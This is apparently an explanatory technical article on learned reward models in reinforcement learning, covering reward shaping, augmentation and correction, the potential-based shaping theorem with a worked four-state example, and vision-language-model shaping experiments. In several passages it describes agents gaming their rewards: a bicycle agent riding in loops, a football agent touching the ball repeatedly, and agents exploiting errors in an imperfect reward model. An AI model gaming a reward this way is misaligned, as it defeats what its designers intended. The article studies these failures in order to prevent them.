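# Learned Reward Models in Reinforcement Learning: Shaping, Augmenting and Correcting the Environment Reward

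## Environment rewards, learned rewards and three ways to combine them

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robot control and driving, and more recently to the later stages of training large language models.

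The reward usually both defines the task and provides the signal from which the agent learns. Many rewards serve one of these functions badly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists rewards that are sparse (almost always zero), delayed (arriving long after the actions that earned them), coarse (one number for a whole series of decisions) or an imperfect proxy for what the designer wants. A reward that a robot receives only after it has reached for, grasped and placed an object is correct but sparse. Mean vehicle speed, used as a proxy for good traffic flow, is dense but wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that maximising it could lead vehicles to block highway on-ramps. According to *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective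 Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024), an agent learns very slowly from a sparse reward that agrees with the designer's aims, and learns unacceptable behaviour from a dense reward that does not.

A learned reward model, written m, can help with either defect. It is a function that scores states, actions or whole outputs, and developers fit it to human or machine feedback, demonstrations or experience. They can use m to speed up learning without changing the goal (reward shaping), to add to the goal (reward augmentation), or to repair or replace an incorrect reward (reward correction).

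### States, returns and policies

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability that action a in state s leads to each next state s′, a reward r for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The environment reward r is the number the task itself returns. A policy π is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions.

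The discounted return adds up the rewards of a run, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends and makes early rewards worth more than late ones. In an example from Murphy (2025), *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17 steps.

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows π:

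V_π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Q_π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

Adv_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

An action with a positive advantage has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state. The advantages in a state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

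An optimal policy earns the highest expected return from every state. If Q* denotes the action values under such a policy, the policy simply takes the best action in each state:

π*(s) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a)

A problem can have several optimal policies, but they all share the same value function. Regret is the difference in expected return between an optimal policy and the policy being evaluated, or V*(s) − V_π(s) from a starting state s.

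### A four-state example

A small example makes these quantities concrete. It has a start state A, an intermediate state B, a decoy D and a goal G that ends the run. From A the agent can move to B or D. From B it can move to G or back to A. From D it can stay or return to A. Entering G gives a reward of 1, every other transition gives 0, and γ = 0.9.

The best route is A–B–G. Its first step gives a reward of 0 and its second a reward of 1, so the return from A is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The best return from B, one step from the goal, is 1. An agent in D needs three steps (D–A–B–G), so the value of D is 0.9² = 0.81. Moving from A to D has an optimal action value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and its advantage under the optimal policy is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. The detour delays the agent, but it can still reach the goal.

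Without discounting (γ = 1), every action in every state would have an optimal value of 1, because the agent could always reach G later for the same return. Murphy makes the same observation about a one-dimensional grid with a single rewarded goal, where γ = 0.9 gives the agent a reason to take the shortest path and γ = 1 does not.

Consider an agent that chooses its action in each state by flipping a fair coin. Its value at A is about 0.52, so its regret from A is about 0.38. Under this policy, moving to B has an advantage of about +0.14, and moving to D has an advantage of about −0.14. An agent that could estimate these two advantages would improve immediately. However, only one of the six possible transitions gives a nonzero reward, so the agent receives only zero rewards until it first moves from B to G. This is a minor problem with four states, but it can prevent learning altogether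 in a long manipulation task, which makes a score for the intermediate states attractive.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Preference-based reward learning uses comparisons because people often find it hard to score a piece of behaviour but fairly easy to say which of two they prefer. The developer collects pairs of trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run, and asks a person which one in each pair they prefer. The label μ is 0 if the person prefers the first trajectory τ₁, 1 if they prefer the second, and ½ for a tie.

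The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to scores. Let m(τ) be the discounted sum of the model's scores along a trajectory. The probability that a person prefers τ₁ is then

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(m(τ₁) − m(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. To fit m, which is usually a neural network, the developer minimises the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

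L(m) = −Σ [(1 − μ) log P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) + μ log P(τ₂ ≻ τ₁)]

Suppose the model scores τ₁ 2 points higher than τ₂. The pair adds about 0.13 to the loss if the person preferred τ₁, and about 2.13 if they preferred τ₂. In the second case, the next update narrows the gap or reverses it. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no further influence on training.

The model assumes that people's choices follow this curve, with fewer errors as the gap in quality widens. This assumption can fail, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for comparisons of whole trajectories instead of short segments, partly to limit the damage when it does.

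Preference data also don't determine the zero point of m or how many points of r a point of m is worth, and both matter once m is added to another reward. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so if every comparison involves trajectories of the same length, adding a constant to the score of every step doesn't change the loss. It can still change the agent's behaviour. In the four-state example, an extra 0.2 on every step would raise the return of A–B–G to 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, but an agent that wandered forever without entering G would collect 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

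### Other sources of a learned score

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists many kinds of feedback besides pairwise comparisons, including rankings, numerical ratings, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language. Ratings are already numbers, but a rating given during training often depends on how good the agent is at that moment. Bahrpeyma recounts a 2017 finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that human trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current behaviour, so that the same action earns praise early in training but not later. Such a rating is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward, and a model trained on it as a reward will average over judgements made against different baselines.

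Developers can also learn a reward from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, they look for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons for caution: demonstrations do not in general determine a unique reward, good demonstrations are not always available, the resulting agent struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people do not always act the way they would want a machine to act.

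The agent's own experience can also supply the score. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Memarian and colleagues that uses the sparse environment reward to rank complete trajectories, then fits a model to those rankings to give a reward at every step. Other methods score a state by the agent's current estimate of V(s). Neither approach needs a human labeller, but the quality of the score is limited by what the agent has already seen.

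Vision-language models represent images and text in a common numerical space, so the goal can be written as a sentence. The score is the similarity between the representations of the current image and the sentence. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a model for the video game Minecraft that researchers trained on a large collection of videos with accompanying text. It compares the most recent frames of play with a written goal, such as shearing a sheep for wool. A single frame may not be enough to confirm that the player has achieved such a goal.

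In the four-state example, suppose one of these sources has produced the scores m(A) = 0, m(B) = 0.5, m(G) = 0 and m(D) = 0.8. The zero at G follows a common convention for states that end a run. The score of D is a mistake that a vision-language model could make if D looked like the goal. Although 0.8 is close to the true value of D (0.81), the ordering is wrong because m ranks the decoy D above B, which is next to the goal.

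### Three formulas and three measures of success

The table gives the reward the agent trains on in each use. Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and m scores s′.

| Use | Training reward | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | A high return under r |
| Augmentation | r + λm | A high return under the weighted sum |
| Correction | r + g | A high return under the true objective, which nobody observes directly |
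| Replacement (limiting case of correction) | m, because g = m − r | A high return under the true objective |

In shaping, Φ is a potential, a function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves, it receives the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. If the designer uses the learned scores as the potential, the agent receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 for moving from A to B and 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72 for moving from A to D. Judged by this first step alone, the decoy D looks better. The designer still evaluates the finished agent on r, that is, on whether and how quickly it reaches G. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a shaping term of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the mistake about D can slow training but doesn't change which route is best.

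Augmentation gives m a permanent place in the objective. The weight λ sets how much environment reward the agent should give up for one point of learned score, and the designer has to choose it because the preference data do not determine it. Augmentation makes sense when r leaves something out. For instance, a robot's environment reward might record whether a package arrived, and a model of human judgements might score how smoothly the robot moved. But the errors in m also become part of the objective. If λ is positive, each step that ends in D adds 0.8λ to the reward, so the combined objective rewards the agent for staying there.

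Correction addresses the possibility that r itself is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward as a proxy reward plus a correction g that depends on the transition. Any true reward can be written this way, because g is defined as the difference between the two. The difficulty is estimating g when the true reward cannot be observed. In the four-state example as it stands, r is right and the correct g is zero everywhere, so any other learned g is at best unnecessary.

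By their test, a proxy reward is misspecified when the policy that is optimal for it earns less true return than the best possible policy. A reward can therefore have the wrong value on many transitions and still pass. For example, adding a potential-based term to the environment reward r changes its value on almost every transition but leaves the optimal policies the same.

In replacement, g cancels r and the agent trains on m alone. This is the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to work in which a reward model is the only source of information about the objective. In the example, replacement would remove the reward of 1 for entering G and leave the reward of 0.8 for entering D. An agent that strongly optimises an imperfect m tends to find errors of this kind.

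Shaping, augmentation and correction can share the same formula. Setting g = λm turns augmentation into correction, and a potential-based term can also serve as g. Two engineers could therefore run identical code and make different claims about it. A rise in the agent's total training reward is evidence of success for augmentation, but not yet for shaping, which is judged by the return under r. It is weaker still as evidence for correction, because the total includes the engineers' own estimate of g, so they need an outside check, such as fresh human judgements of the agent's behaviour.

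### What different authors mean by "shaping"

The literature does not give these uses distinct names. Murphy applies "reward shaping" to any new reward r + F, including a version that multiplies F by a learned weight, and treats the potential-based form as the special case that comes with a guarantee. Giving a football-playing agent extra reward for touching the ball counts as shaping in this broad sense, even though the agent may learn to touch the ball repeatedly and never try to win. Kaufmann and colleagues describe shaping more loosely, as transforming the reward signal into one more suitable for learning. In work on language models, the word can also mean rescaling a reward model's score, for example with a function that flattens very high values. This rescaling adds nothing to an environment reward and need not involve one.

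"Shaping" has an older meaning, from the psychology of behaviour. Bahrpeyma notes that evaluative feedback from a human observer is shaping in this original sense. In TAMER, one of the best-known systems that use such feedback, the agent chooses the actions for which it predicts the most human reward. This is replacement in the terms used above, and Bahrpeyma also classifies it that way.

Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review proposes a stricter vocabulary and acknowledges that the categories are its own. It classifies methods by what happens to the environment reward, r, in the training signal. Additive shaping keeps r and adds another term, while replacement substitutes a learned or generated reward. Redistribution and relabelling reassign the task reward across time steps or goals, and a last class of methods leaves the reward alone and changes another part of the learning process. The review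 is mainly about terms that keep changing during training, so it classes a potential fitted once and then frozen as static shaping.

These categories overlap only partly with shaping, augmentation and correction. Additive shaping, in Bahrpeyma's sense, includes novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses are generally not potential-based and can change the optimal policy. While the bonus is in use, the agent optimises the sum of r and the bonus, as in augmentation, but the designer usually still judges the result by r.

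Reward repair is harder to classify. Its formula, r + g, is additive, but Bahrpeyma's additive class takes r as the reference objective, and repair is used when r may be wrong. Repair is closer to replacement in how success is measured, since the review allows replacement to be assessed by an outside criterion such as human judgement or a separate evaluator.

Redistribution spreads the return of a whole trajectory over its individual steps, for example by dividing the final score of a language model's answer among its words or word fragments. Bahrpeyma cites a proof by Chan and colleagues that one such scheme is equivalent to potential-based shaping, so that scheme is grouped with shaping here, although the review puts it in a separate category. Relabelling scores a transition as if the state the agent happened to reach had been the goal, and it does not in general preserve the original return.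 Neither relabelling nor the methods that leave the reward unchanged correspond to any of the three formulas.

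## What potential-based shaping preserves, and why

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. A Danish article on the balancing stage, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), reports that the agent's only feedback was a penalty for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, and in the first 151 attempts of one training run its longest ride was 7 metres. An agent at that stage will almost never reach a distant goal by luck, so it would learn almost nothing from a reward given only at the goal.

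*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) recounts a case in which an agent rewarded for progress towards the goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the general reason for such failures: if an agent gains reward by entering an area and loses none by leaving it, it can keep gaining reward by going in and out.

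The same thing can happen in the four-state example. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.45 for each move from A to B and no penalty for moving back. The direct route A–B–G then returns 0.45 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.35. Moving back and forth between A and B forever returns 0.45 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37, so an agent that maximises this reward never enters G.

### The theorem and its proof

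In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that the potential-based shaping reward pays for progress without this side effect:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in any discounted Markov decision process. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.5, the move from A to B still earns a bonus of 0.45, but the move back now carries a penalty of 0.5. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which exactly cancels the bonus.

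The proof starts from a single trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. The return with shaping, G′, is therefore

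G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

This holds on every trajectory, so it also holds on average for every policy. All policies that start in the same state have their expected return shifted by the same constant, and their ranking stays as it was. Fixing the first action changes nothing in the argument, which gives the same shift for the optimal action values:

Q*′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action before shaping is still the best action afterwards.

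Beyond the theorem itself, the proof shows that shaping leaves every policy's regret unchanged, because regret is the difference between two values in the same state and Φ(s) cancels. The proof does not use the transition probabilities, so a designer can shape the reward without knowing the environment's dynamics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential-based shaping to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path.

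Bahrpeyma points out that a loop can earn a net shaping reward, although writers often summarise the result by saying that none does. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays in a state with potential −1 earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 on every step, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. An agent that leaves at once for a state with potential 0, and stays there, also earns 1, all of it on the first step. Loops never earn more in total shaping reward than the alternatives from the same starting state.

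### The four-state example under shaping

The table uses the learned scores from the four-state example as the potential: 0 for A and G, 0.5 for B, and a mistaken 0.8 for the decoy D.

| Move | Environment reward r | Shaping reward F | Training reward r + F | Q* without shaping | Q* with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A to D | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
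| B to G | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| D to D | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.729 | −0.071 |
| D to A | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The best route, A–B–G, returns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, as it did before shaping. Every return from A is unchanged because Φ(A) = 0.

An agent that goes to D and stays there forever receives 0.72 at first and then loses 0.08 on every later step. The discounted losses add up to 0.08 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.08 × 9 = 0.72, so the return is 0, the same as under r. A detour through D and back (A–D–A–B–G) returns 0.729 with or without shaping.

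The two columns of Q* differ by the same amount in both rows for each state (0.5 for B and 0.8 for D), so the best move in each state is the same in both columns. The error in m(D) therefore does not change which policy is best, but an agent needs some experience of D to learn that lower reward later offsets the larger first reward.

### Which other shaping rewards are safe

The 1999 paper also proved a converse. Among shaping rewards that depend only on the state, the action and the next state, the potential-based form is the only one that preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition dynamics and the environment reward turn out to be. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless, but it adds no guidance.)

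Roughly, if F is not potential-based, then some two endless routes from the same state have different totals of F. We can then construct a task where the agent chooses between those routes and the one with the smaller total is slightly better under r. Adding F to r makes the other route better.

This converse still allows other shaping rewards to be harmless in some tasks. In the four-state example, a plain bonus b for moving from A to B is harmless if b is below about 0.21. Above that value, shuttling between A and B yields a higher return than finishing. A bonus of 0.05 is safe here, but it would change the best policy in a task where some other first move was better than moving from A to B by less than 0.05. A designer who knows the task well enough can work out which bonuses are safe in it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts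 and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

Most designers know something about the dynamics but not everything. The original converse did not cover them because it assumed that any state might follow any other. In a grid world, for example, a designer may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent can't jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues proved that even with such partial knowledge, potential-based shaping is still the only safe additive form, under a much weaker assumption. They assumed that whenever two different states could follow the current one, a different action could lead to each, so the agent might be able to choose between them.

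Designers sometimes want to score actions, for example to record the advice "in A, go to B". A potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action can express this, but it shifts the optimal value of each action by a different amount. Suppose the advice gives the move from A to B a potential of 0.5 and the move from A to D a potential of 0. The optimal values with shaping become 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the move to B and 0.729 for the move to D. An agent that picks the higher value goes to D, even though B is the better move. Behboudian and colleagues correct this by having the agent add Φ(s, a) back to its learned values before comparing them, a step that is never needed when the potential depends only on the state.

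### Shaping as a choice of initial values

If shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, its benefit must come from changing how the agent learns that policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) found that for one important class of learners, a good initial guess of the Q-values can do everything potential-based shaping does.

The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one estimated value Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each transition it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

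Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts with every Q-value at 0 and receives the shaping reward F. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) for every action. Given the same experiences, both learners' Q-values change by the same amount at every update.

The first update in the four-state example shows why. Let α = ½, and suppose the agent stays in D for one step. For the learner with shaping, the term in square brackets is −0.08 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.08, so its value falls from 0 to −0.04. For the learner without shaping, the term is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, so its value falls from 0.8 to 0.76. The potential enters through F in the first case and through the initial values in the second, but both values change by the same amount. By induction, the two tables always differ by exactly Φ(s).

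Whether the learners also behave in the same way depends on how they choose actions. The gap Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so the learners will choose alike under any rule that depends only on differences between values. Wiewiora lists the usual rules of this kind, which are always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random moves, and softmax, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its value rises. A rule that picks actions in proportion to their values would behave differently. With values of 1 and 2, it would pick the better action two thirds of the time, but adding 10 to both values would reduce that to about 52%.

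Wiewiora extends the equivalence to Sarsa, the algorithm behind the bicycle agent, and to related methods, and recommends that learners with a table of discrete states initialize it with Φ and leave the reward unchanged. Large problems rarely allow this. A robot with continuous joint angles, for example, has no such table, and Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful there. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for learners that use neural networks, where one update also changes the estimates for other states.

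The equivalence means that a learned reward model used as a potential gives the agent an initial estimate of each state's value, which later experience can override.

### When the potential equals the optimal value

If the potential is a guess about value, the ideal guess is V* itself. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, work out what the agent then receives. The expected training reward for taking action a in state s is

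E[r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the action's advantage under the optimal policy. It is zero for the best action and negative for all others.

In the four-state example, V* is 0.9 at A, 1 at B, 0.81 at D and 0 at G. The move from A to B now earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the move from A to D earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. From B, entering G earns 0 and going back to A earns −0.19. From D, returning to A earns 0 and staying earns −0.081. An agent could find the best route by looking only one step ahead and avoiding every move with a negative reward. With the scores in m as the potential, an agent that looks only one step ahead would go from A to D.

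Ng and colleagues had already noted that with this potential every state has an optimal value of zero, so the agent only has to learn the non-zero action values. Zou and colleagues think this understates the benefit, because the agent does not know in advance which action values are zero. They argue that this potential helps because the agent finds out about a mistake on the step where it makes it.

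In a random environment, this is true only on average. Suppose the best action in a state with V* = 0.45 leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The training reward is then 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 half the time and 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 the other half. The agent can't conclude from a single negative reward that it chose badly, so it still has to average over several attempts.

In practice, the potential can only approximate V*. A designer who knew V* would have little need for reinforcement learning, since they could find the best action in each state from V* and a model of the transitions.

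### Exact advantages and estimated ones

Many algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of action values. They make an action more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In exact terms, shaping cannot affect them. The potential drops out of the advantage for any policy π:

[Q_π(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V_π(s) − Φ(s)] = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

But an agent has to estimate the advantage, and a common estimate uses a single step:

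reward + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Here V̂, called the critic, is the agent's current estimate of the state values. It may be zero everywhere at the start of training. For the agent that flips a fair coin in every state, the exact advantages at A are about +0.14 for the move to B and −0.14 for the move to D. Without shaping, the one-step estimate is 0 for both moves, so the agent learns nothing from them. With m as the potential, the estimates are 0.45 for B and 0.72 for D, which favours the wrong move.

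The critic gradually corrects this as it learns from the training reward. Its estimates approach V_π(s) − Φ(s), which for this policy is about 0.52 at A, 0.24 at B and −0.37 at D. The estimate for the move to D becomes 0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.37) − 0.52, or about −0.14, and the estimate for the move to B settles at about +0.14. The potential has cancelled, so the shaped and unshaped agents' one-step estimates match again. Shaping affects these estimates most while the critic is still inaccurate, and whether it helps or misleads the agent during that period depends on how good the potential is.

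If an agent instead waits until the end of a run and learns from the whole return, shaping lowers each return from state s by exactly Φ(s), whatever the agent did afterwards, so it doesn't favour any action. This shift can make the estimates less noisy when Φ(s) is close to the typical return from s, but it gives the agent no information about a run that never reached the goal.

### Conditions for the guarantee

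The proof relies on γᵀΦ(s_T) disappearing at the end of the run, and it can fail to do so in several ways. (The theorem also assumes a potential that stays fixed during training; potentials that change need a separate argument.)

In a task that never ends, the potential must be bounded. For example, in an endless corridor with cells 0, 1, 2, … and no environment reward, every policy is equally good. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the potential of cell n is 1/0.9ⁿ, which grows without limit, each step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1/0.9ⁿ⁺¹ − 1/0.9ⁿ = 0. Staying in cell 0 forever earns −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −1, so shaping has made walking forward better than staying. Any potential on a finite set of states is bounded, and so is a reward model whose output the developer clips to a fixed range.

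The discount factor in F must also be the one the agent uses. If a programmer leaves it out, the shaping term becomes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which no longer penalizes staying in D. With the scores in m, A–B–G is still the better choice in the four-state example, returning 0.95 against 0.8 for staying in D. But preference data do not determine the scale of m, and if all the scores were twice as large, staying in D would return more than A–B–G, 1.6 against 1.0.

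Most practical tasks do end, and this is where designers are most likely to lose the guarantee. If a run stops after N steps, the shaped return is

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions affect both where the run ends and how long it takes, so the middle term can favour one policy over another. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. From a start state with potential 0, one action ends the run with a reward of 0 in a state with potential 1,000. Another ends it with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10. The second action is better, but with shaping the first earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ. The worse action therefore has the higher shaped return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, it earns 900 and the better action earns 109.

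Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends fixes this. Both terminal terms in this example then vanish, and the rewards are 0 and 100 again. The last step now cancels any shaping reward the agent has gained or lost along the way. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final shaping reward F to zero instead, but explains in the 2017 paper that this doesn't work because the sum then stops at the second-to-last state, whose potential can distort the choice in the same way.

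A task with a single terminal state needs the same care. In the four-state example, adding 0.2 to the reward on every step made wandering forever (a return of 2) better than reaching G (1.28). This constant is a potential-based reward with Φ = −2 in every state, since 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. It would be harmless in a task without an end, but here it breaks the rule that terminal states have zero potential, because Φ(G) is also −2. With Φ(G) = 0, the last step earns an extra 2 instead of 0.2, so A–B–G returns 0.2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9. Its advantage over wandering is then 0.9, the same as without shaping.

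Time limits create terminal states that are easy to overlook. Suppose the designer doubles the scores in m, so that Φ(D) = 1.6, and restarts every run after five steps. An agent that is in D when the time runs out keeps 0.9⁵ × 1.6, or about 0.94, which is more than the 0.9 it would earn by going to G. If the potential is set to zero on the fifth step, that step subtracts 1.6 and the agent's total return for staying in D is 0. Grześ notes that the zero applies only to the run that stops there. In runs that pass through D, it can keep its usual potential. A neural network used as a potential will not produce these zeros, so the code that computes F has to insert them.

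The same rule applies when several agents learn together. Grześ reports that two groups independently proved that potential-based shaping preserves Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. But a non-zero terminal potential can create new equilibria. In a two-step game that Grześ discusses, two agents share a payoff of 10, 9 or −10, and they get −10 if they fail to coordinate. If a designer left a potential of 30 on the −10 outcome, with no discounting, that outcome would be worth 20 to each agent, and neither would have any reason to avoid it.

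## Learning the potential, and the cost of a bad one

The invariance theorem holds for any function of the state, so a designer who can't write down a useful potential can fit one to data instead. Errors in the fitted potential don't change which policy is best, but they can make the agent take much longer to find it.

### Sources of a learned potential

The ideal potential is V*, so the agent's own value estimates are a natural substitute. Bahrpeyma cites a 2010 method by Grześ and Kudenko that revises the potential as those estimates improve. In a sparse task, however, the estimates usually start near zero everywhere, and a flat potential gives no guidance. Value estimates help more when they come from a version of the task that is easier to run, such as a simulation. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes work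 by Westenbroek and colleagues, who obtained a value function in simulation for balancing a pole on a cart and used it to shape further learning. The agent could then learn with a discount factor of zero, considering only the next reward. When the value function was too inaccurate, the researchers had to raise the discount factor.

Demonstrations can supply a potential that is high near the states a demonstrator visited and low elsewhere. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, list several such methods, including one by Suay and colleagues that learns a reward by inverse reinforcement learning and then uses it for shaping. In principle, shaping does not limit the agent to the demonstrator's skill, but the quality of the demonstrations still affects how fast the agent learns. Jeon and colleagues report that Malysheva and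 colleagues used video data to shape the learning of a simulated two-legged runner, and that the gain in learning speed depended strongly on the quality of the reference motion.

A model fitted to preferences can also serve as the potential. The designer collects comparisons of single states, fits m with the Bradley-Terry loss, and sets Φ = m except at terminal states, where Φ must be zero. The arbitrary scale and zero point of m do not affect the optimal policy when m enters the reward only through F.

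A vision-language model can make these comparisons instead of a person. The alternative is to use the similarity between an image and a written goal directly, as MineCLIP does. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2025 study by Klissarov and colleagues, which found that these similarity scores matched the true task poorly. Reward models fitted to an AI system's preferences worked best in that study, although they were still noisy and sometimes rewarded unwanted behaviour.

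### A potential fitted to a vision-language model's preferences

Müller and Kudenko call their method VLM-PBRS. The agent explores for 10,000 steps while the program stores camera images. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored images and sends each pair to a vision-language model, together with a short goal such as "Open the microwave door." The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference. A smaller neural network m learns to score images from these labels, and the potential is

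Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(m(s)), with Φ(s) = 0 at terminal states

The function σ keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9. Since the goal reward is 1, a step that ends the run at the goal earns a training reward of at least 0.1.

They tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks. Four came from Meta-World, in which an arm manipulates an object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, where many irrelevant objects are also in view. The environment reward r was 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. They compared four training rewards:

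- r alone
- a hand-designed dense reward, which used exact positions of the gripper and the object
- r plus the raw score of a model fitted to vision-language preferences, taken from an earlier method called RL-VLM-F
- r plus the potential-based reward from VLM-PBRS

Müller and Kudenko trained each configuration five times. To limit computation, they used vision-language models with 16 billion and 8 billion parameters, each of which runs on a single graphics processor. They measured label accuracy separately, on all ordered pairs of 100 images from expert runs of each task. Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%.

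| Task | Label accuracy | r plus potential-based reward | r plus raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster than r alone | Similar gain |
| Top-burner | 70.2% | Faster than r alone | Interfered with learning |
| Light-switch | 60.4% | Faster than r alone | Interfered with learning |
| Button-press | 59.4% | Faster than r alone and the hand-designed reward | Interfered with learning |
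| Window-open | 54.7% | Faster than r alone | Similar gain |
| Door-open | 48.5% | Slightly better than r alone | Could fall below r alone |
| Drawer-open | 47.7% | Slightly better than r alone | Could fall below r alone |

On button-press and window-open, all VLM-PBRS runs moved towards the optimal policy within the first 200,000 of one million steps. Learning was slower and less reliable on the kitchen tasks, even though the labels there were more accurate. The kitchen tasks have more complex states and actions, so a comparison between tasks can't isolate the effect of label quality.

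Labels with an accuracy of only 59% helped so much on button-press because many of the wrong labels were offset by right ones. The vision-language model was strongly biased towards the second image, choosing it in 81% of comparisons. When it chooses the second image in both orders, one label is right and the other wrong, so the two roughly cancel when m learns from them. The useful information comes from the pairs for which it picks the same image in both orders. From the published counts, there can be at most about 1,900 such pairs out of 4,950, and the model must have been right on at least three quarters of them to reach 59% overall.

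### Dividing a final score among the steps

In language-model training, a reward model usually scores a complete answer, so the only reward arrives after the last token (a word or a fragment of one). *Dense Reward for Free* (Chan et al., 2024) divides this score among all the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and determine how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score.

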